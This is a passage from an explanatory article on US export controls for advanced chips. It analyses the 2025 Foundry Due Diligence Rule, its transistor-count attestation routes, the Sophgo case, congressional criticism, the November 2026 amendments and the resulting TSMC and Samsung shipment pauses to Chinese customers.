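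Even with these attestations, a foundry needed a licence or a licence exception to send chips that really were above the thresholds, such as Nvidia's data-centre processors. One exception allowed it to send controlled chips to private companies outside D:5 countries and Macau for development, production or storage. BIS now restricted that exception to chips from approved or authorized designers, so TSMC could still send Nvidia's dies to a packaging plant in Malaysia, for example, if the plant's owner was not based in a D:5 country.

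### Vetting, reports and dates

Foundries also had to complete a 21-question "know your customer" form about each authorized designer they worked for. The questions included whether the company lacked a website, whether its managers overlapped with those of a blacklisted entity, whether the order was too large for a company of its size, and whether someone outside the transaction was paying. A "yes" counted as a red flag, which the foundry had to resolve before going ahead.

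Several of these questions would have been relevant to Sophgo, but the form would not have applied to it because a company based in Beijing cannot be an authorized designer. The form is more useful against a secretly Chinese-owned intermediary in Taiwan or an allied country. Without the form, such a company could have used the first route by supplying a false datasheet.

Every quarter, the foundry also had to send BIS the completed forms, the designers' contact details, and the names and quantities of the controlled or presumed-controlled chips it had sold them. The first report was due on 31 May 2025 and covered shipments up to 30 April. That period began on 31 January according to the rule's preamble, but on 15 January according to the regulation itself.

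The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, but companies had until 31 January to comply. Shipments already on their way by then could be completed until 3 March, and the public could comment until 14 March.

The rule was written in haste and contained drafting errors. The published licence table applied the worldwide requirement to the whole entry "except 3A090.a", which was the category at issue. BIS fixed this in February 2025 with a correction under the same title, noting that another section already stated the requirement properly. The correction did not fix another paragraph, which says foundries must presume a chip is controlled if its package has *below* 30 billion transistors. The preamble shows that BIS meant above.

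BIS expected the burden to be light. It forecast 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions taking 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. That estimate almost certainly excludes the time needed to investigate a customer's ownership. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, co-written by former TSMC lawyer Fang-Wei Lin, the rule was broader than the industry had expected and placed the most significant compliance duties on foundries.

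### Whose word counts?

Before the rule, a foundry could generally classify a chip from the customer's stated specifications unless a red flag made it doubt them, so a dishonest customer's order could proceed if the foundry noticed nothing wrong. Under the rule, the foundry had to treat the chip as controlled unless someone qualified vouched for it. The customer's own statement was enough only if the customer was an approved or authorized designer.

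On the first route, BIS still had to trust what the designer said, and it had not vetted authorized designers in advance. The other two routes are harder to cheat because the company that packages a chip can see how many dies go into it and whether they sit beside HBM, without needing to know how fast the chip will run.

### Two illustrative orders

The following example uses published figures to show how the rule would treat two chips. Neither calculation comes from BIS or TSMC.

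Under the rule, a foundry can estimate a die's transistor count as follows:

Approximated transistor count = die area × transistor density of the process node

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. BIS acknowledged that a count calculated from this density may be well above the true one. In borderline cases, the foundry may instead estimate the count from the design file. It then adds up the counts for all dies in the package that are made at 16/14 nm or below.

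Tom's Hardware gives the area of the Ascend 910B's die as 665.6 square millimetres. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* gives the density of TSMC's original 7 nm process as about 91.2 million transistors per square millimetre for its densest cells and 65 million for its high-performance cells. At those densities, a die of that size would have about 60.7 billion or 43.3 billion transistors, respectively. Both totals exceed 30 billion and the 40 billion planned for 2029.

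Suppose Sophgo had placed its order under the new rule:

- It could not have used the designer route, because its headquarters are in China. A truthful datasheet would not have helped either, since the die's estimated performance is well above the 3A090.a thresholds.
- If TSMC had packaged the chip itself, it would have found too many transistors to make the attestation.
- An approved OSAT would have found the same, and a Chinese packaging company could not have made a valid attestation at all.

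TSMC would have needed a licence, which BIS would very probably have refused. Red Flag 19 was much easier to avoid because it applied only to chips with both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The lower estimate for this die is under 50 billion, and a customer could have ordered bare dies without mentioning the memory.

Splitting the design into smaller dies would not have worked either, if the packaging company was honest. At the higher density figure, two 300 mm² dies would have about 27 billion transistors each, but the rule applies to the total for the package, about 55 billion.

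Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855, a phone processor also made on TSMC's 7 nm process, has around 6.7 billion transistors, according to WikiChip Fuse, which is less than a quarter of the limit. Qualcomm is an approved designer, so its datasheet would be enough. The chip's AI hardware performs a little over 7 trillion operations a second. If these are 8-bit operations, its total processing performance would be about 56.

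A Chinese designer with an identical chip could not use its own datasheet, but it could have TSMC or an approved packaging company such as ASE package the chip and confirm the transistor count. If it used a Chinese packaging company, nobody could give a valid attestation, and the foundry would have to treat a phone processor as a data-centre AI chip. CSIS therefore advised Chinese designers to switch to approved packaging companies outside China.

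For chips made at 16 nm, finding someone to attest to the transistor count matters more than the count itself. TSMC's 7 nm process has 3.3 times the gate density of its 16 nm process, according to WikiChip Fuse. At that ratio, a 16 nm die would need more than 1,000 square millimetres to hold 30 billion transistors, which is larger than standard lithography equipment can print in one exposure.

The transistor limit is also a fairly loose test of performance. At 7 nm, it allows a die of about 329 square millimetres. If such a die matched the 910B's performance per square millimetre (about 9.4 by the estimate given earlier), its total processing performance would be around 3,100, well above 3A090.a's lower threshold of 1,600 for dense chips. The chip would still legally be controlled if it was meant for data centres, but an honest transistor count by the packaging company would have overcome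 the presumption. BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit would be an advanced AI chip, which is true of the most powerful processors but not of every chip in the category.

### How the rule differed from the order

| | November 2024 order | January 2025 rule as issued |
|---|---|---|
| Addressee | TSMC | All foundries and OSATs exporting chips subject to the EAR |
| Customers | Chinese | Worldwide, with easier terms for designers in Taiwan and allied countries |
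| Node | 7 nm or more advanced | 16/14 nm or below, or non-planar transistors |
| Test | Whether the chip was for AI accelerators or GPUs; details unpublished | Attested performance or transistor count |
| Publicity | Unpublished letter | Federal Register, with a comment period |
| Exceptions | Licence; phone and car chips reportedly unaffected | Three ways to overcome the presumption, licence exceptions or a licence |

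The tests may have been more alike than the table suggests. Two days before BIS released the rule, TrendForce's *Biden's AI Chip Export Curbs in the Works* (2025) reported that TSMC was applying criteria such as die size and transistor count to its Chinese AI orders. If so, TSMC was already using much the same measurements that BIS then required of every foundry.

The rule covered far more chips and companies than the order, but it was milder on small 7 nm AI chips for Chinese customers. The order reportedly required a licence for these chips, while the rule required none if an approved OSAT packaged them and confirmed their transistor count. BIS has not said publicly whether it withdrew the order, so it is unclear whether TSMC could ship chips this way.

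Publishing the criteria helped honest companies. In November 2024, DIGITIMES had remarked that foundries were acting without a formal ban, whereas BIS had officially announced the 2022 and 2023 controls. Under the rule, designers could work out in advance whether their chips would pass, although smugglers could do the same.

TSMC seems to have gone beyond the requirements. CSIS cited reports that TSMC had stopped shipping orders for packaging in China even when an approved OSAT ran the plant, although the approved-OSAT route set no condition on location. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC bans more chip sales to China* also described TSMC's reported restrictions as stricter than the government's. The rule does not support the article's claim that AMD, Intel and Nvidia would now need licences to sell mainstream graphics chips in China, because all three were approved designers and the presumption did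 not apply to their own sales.

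## Is the foundry rule still in force, and has it closed the gap?

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule is still in force, in a stricter version that took effect on 19 November 2026. For the previous 18 months, it was unclear how far the rule still bound foundries, because BIS had stopped enforcing another regulation that the rule relied on. The stricter version largely stops Chinese designers from ordering advanced chips based on a transistor count. It does less to stop orders from intermediaries that hide their Chinese owners.

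### The worldwide licence requirement

Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is and on its destination or recipient. The foundry rule's presumption dealt mainly with what the item is. The AI Diffusion Rule covered destination and recipient by requiring a licence for 3A090.a chips worldwide. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in the regulations.

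One reading of this announcement was that the worldwide licence requirement had lapsed for everyone. A foundry would still have to presume that a die was controlled, but it could send the die to an unlisted designer in Singapore, for example, without a licence, so it would have little reason to collect datasheets or transistor counts. The other reading was that BIS had given up only its plan for licensing AI chips worldwide, and that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries because the foundry rule was a separate regulation that BIS had never disowned.

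BIS certainly treated the foundry rule as still in force when it extended one of the rule's deadlines. On 7 April 2026, six days before authorized designers would have had to start applying for approved status, it moved that date to 31 December. In *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), BIS explained that designers needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers, compared with 33 on the original list. But the extension concerned ways to overcome the presumption, and BIS did not discuss whether the worldwide licence requirement still applied.

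The second reading was probably better, since the requirement was still in the published text. Foundries seem to have followed the requirement. Representative Moolenaar of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS on 6 August 2026 that "to our knowledge, foundries including TSMC have adhered to the rule". He added that many in the industry appeared to share his interpretation.

### The May 2026 guidance and Moolenaar's letter

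The same announcement had caused a similar problem for finished AI chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell models, need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is. Beijing criticised the guidance, although *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers described it as a clarification more than a new restriction.

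Others took the guidance as evidence of a lapse. The Washington think tank FDD noted in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) that companies could keep operating components they had already bought, and inferred that American firms had sold chips illicitly. BIS may have made that allowance because its own position had been unclear, so the inference goes too far. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) refers to an "18-month enforcement gap", but the guidance came only a little over 12 months after the May 2025 announcement. Trump administration officials disputed that there had been a gap.

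The guidance settled whether a foundry needed a licence to send dies to a buyer with a known Chinese parent, but not whether it needed one for an unlisted designer outside China with no known Chinese owner, which is what a well-disguised front company would appear to be.

Moolenaar's letter asked BIS to settle this. He warned that if foundries decided the licence requirement did not apply to them, the risk of another failure like the Sophgo case would increase dramatically. The House Select Committee on China published two possible remedies in the letter:

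- BIS could issue guidance, like that of 31 May, stating that the worldwide requirement still applied to exports by foundries.
- BIS could formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and create a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and OSATs.

Sophgo is an awkward example for his argument, because exporting 3A090.a chips to Chinese companies already required a licence before the AI Diffusion Rule. If Sophgo had repeated its order in 2026, TSMC would have needed a licence on either reading. The doubt about which reading was correct mattered for a Huawei supplier that presented itself as a Taiwanese or Singaporean company.

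BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule separately in January 2025. The House Select Committee on China's press release, *Moolenaar* (2026), added to the confusion by saying that the Biden administration rolled the controls on Chinese-owned companies and the list of vetted customers into the AI Diffusion Rule in 2024, and that the Trump administration rescinded that rule in 2025. But in his own letter, Moolenaar asks for the rescission as something still to be done.

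Moolenaar also requested a staff briefing by 31 August on whether BIS had found any diversion caused by foundries not following the rule. Commerce and TSMC did not respond when Reuters asked about the letter. In June another Republican, Senator Jim Banks, had co-written a letter urging the administration to tighten rules to stop contract manufacturers from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas units, Alper reported.

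### Could a designer stay under the transistor limit?

In an April 2026 report, the House Select Committee on China said the rule was too weak even if every foundry followed it. The committee objected that a Chinese designer could stay just below the transistor limit, leave out HBM, and still have an allied foundry make AI chips that exceeded the US performance limits. It called this "a fundamental flaw" and wanted Congress to direct BIS to remove the exceptions for chips with low transistor counts and for chips without HBM.

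The earlier performance estimate for a 7 nm die just under the limit supports the committee, since it is well above the lower 3A090.a threshold. A buyer could also make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them.

The rule the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025 was stricter in one respect than the committee's account of it. A data-centre chip above the performance thresholds still needed a licence whatever its transistor count, so a designer without one would normally have had to mislead the foundry about the chip's performance or purpose. The foundry or an approved outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) also had to package the chip, which prevented the designer from taking bare dies to China and combining them there.

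In another respect, the rule was looser than the committee described. Designers could include HBM, since only the higher limits due from 2027 required leaving it out.

The committee did not name a chip shown to have passed through this gap. It mentioned a "classification dispute" over the S60, an AI chip that TSMC made for the Chinese designer Enflame. NBC News had reported in February 2026 on research into whether the S60 was subject to the controls. TSMC replied that the chip "does not meet the criteria for classification as a controlled AI chip" and that a third-party report claiming otherwise had since been corrected. The committee mentioned neither the denial nor the correction.

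TSMC's statement gave no performance figures, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion. TSMC cited the chip's "technical features and applications", and applications can determine whether a chip is controlled because 3A090.a excludes weaker chips that are not meant for data centres. The S60 is therefore weak evidence of evasion. If TSMC is right, the case better illustrates how hard it is to classify a chip from the outside, which was BIS's original argument for counting transistors.

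The chip industry had reasons to want broad exceptions. In its comment on the rule, SIA (2025), the trade association for US chip companies, asked the new administration to consider that roughly 70% of the industry's revenue comes from overseas customers. It added that companies spend about 20% of revenue on research and development. These figures explain why the industry fears losing foreign customers but don't help decide whether 30 billion transistors is the right limit.

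Small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the exceptions, according to 이 (2026) in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a report in a South Korean electronics newspaper. For them, having a packaging firm count the transistors in an ordinary chip was quicker than applying to BIS. The packaging firms benefited too, and six of the 24 on BIS's original list were South Korean. Removing the exceptions for everyone, as the committee proposed, would have sent many harmless chips into a licensing system that was already struggling to process designers' applications on time.

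### The November 2026 amendments

BIS chose a middle course and removed the exceptions based on the designer's nationality. Its interim final rule, filed on 16 November 2026, took effect three days later. Most of the rule concerns data centres abroad, which now need a licence to supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. Unusually, BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

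For foundries, the change concerns the two routes that depend on a transistor count. As 이 explains, neither is available any longer if the designer is located in, or has its ultimate parent's headquarters in, one of these places:

- Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which cover countries of concern for national security, missile technology or arms embargoes, including China and Russia;
- Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS added because of the risk of diversion.

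Only the route for approved and authorized designers remains open to such companies. Chinese companies cannot use that either, because the 2025 rule already barred them from both groups. The effect depends on who designed the chip:

| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized | Own datasheet | Own datasheet |
| Neither, with no location or parent in the affected countries | Transistor count | Transistor count |
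| Neither, from Singapore or another of the five added countries | Transistor count | Approved status or a licence |
| Chinese | Transistor count | Licence |

The foundry rule addresses the committee's criticism for designers that are openly Chinese. It also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany or Japan, because the test includes the ultimate parent. According to 이, BIS particularly wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up disguised companies in Southeast Asia and splitting designs into chips small enough to pass.

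The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS replaced that requirement by restoring the earlier ones for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and adding the five others. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Advanced chips made in Taiwan therefore remain subject to US rules, though they do not always need a licence.

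BIS also kept the licence exception that lets foundries send approved designers' controlled dies abroad for packaging. The exception matters more now that exporting advanced chips to Malaysia and Singapore, which have large packaging industries, requires a licence.

BIS carried out the first half of Moolenaar's second proposal by rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The other half was a separate worldwide requirement for foundries, which the summary in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does not mention. BIS also wrote there that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". A foundry accused of skipping checks between May 2025 and November 2026 would probably quote that sentence in its defence.

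The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Because this is an interim final rule, it applies in the meantime, and BIS can revise it afterwards.

### Intermediaries outside the listed countries

Suppose Huawei secretly controls a chip designer in Taiwan whose Taiwanese managers appear to own it, so the foundry would see no Chinese parent. As an authorized designer, the company could order a die like the Ascend 910B's with a false datasheet, provided its answers to the foundry's "know your customer" questions raised no suspicion. Extending the application deadline gave a dishonest designer more than eight extra months in which it needed only to deceive the foundry.

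The end of the worldwide licence requirement may have opened another route to Huawei. If BIS has not replaced it for foundries, a die presumed to be controlled needs a licence only when it is going to a listed country or to a company with a Chinese parent. A foundry that didn't know about a customer's hidden owner could send the die to an address in Taiwan without applying for a licence. The law would still prohibit delivery to Huawei, but the foundry would have to discover the connection for itself. TSMC was in a similar position with Sophgo.

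TSMC seems to be vetting customers more closely. It now examines their locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters story carried in The Straits Times. The checks also cover orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and Southeast Asia.

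### TSMC and Samsung pause shipments

The amendments had an immediate commercial effect. Two people told Reuters that TSMC had given instructions to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. Chinese designers could generally still use TSMC's 28 nm and 40 nm processes if the chip had no HBM and needed no advanced packaging. Those two conditions appear to go beyond the presumption, which starts at 16/14 nm. TSMC said it would comply with the new regulations as applicable and would not comment on market rumours.

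Another source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had still been using TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the source is right, the halt TSMC imposed in November 2024 was partial or temporary, and the transistor-count routes are the obvious explanation for how the work continued. The amendments would also have cut off an actual supply of AI chips, whether or not any of those chips exceeded the thresholds.

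Samsung also told Chinese customers that it was stopping some shipments. Citing the Financial Times, *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) names the customers affected as Baidu's AI chip unit Kunlun and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Samsung did not stop everything it makes for them, and the size of the pause is unknown. The new rule applied to TSMC and Samsung from the same day, unlike the November 2024 letter.

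The pauses extend well beyond AI processors. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists smartphone, television and automotive chips among those at risk. According to reports collected in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026), the affected customers include Xiaomi, which designs some of its own phone processors, and many Chinese designers of car chips. TSMC also paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it reviewed compliance.

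Faisal describes the cause as the end of an exemption for chips with non-AI uses, but the 2025 rule had no separate exemption of that kind for foundries. A Chinese designer's phone processor was usually allowed because of its low transistor count. Since 19 November, the foundry must treat such a processor as a data-centre AI chip, whatever its transistor count. Phone makers that buy their processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek should be less affected, because both are approved designers.

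An industry source told the Financial Times that Washington would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the delay could seriously disrupt production. There could be many such chips. InternetUA's *TSMC призупинила постачання чипів через нові обмеження США* (2026) notes that 14 and 16 nm processes remain common in car electronics and consumer devices. Reviewing applications for harmless chips also takes time that officials could spend examining suspicious ones.

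China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect can continue under the old terms until 21 December 2026. By early December, there was no public report that TSMC or Samsung had resumed the paused shipments or that BIS had granted any of the licences.
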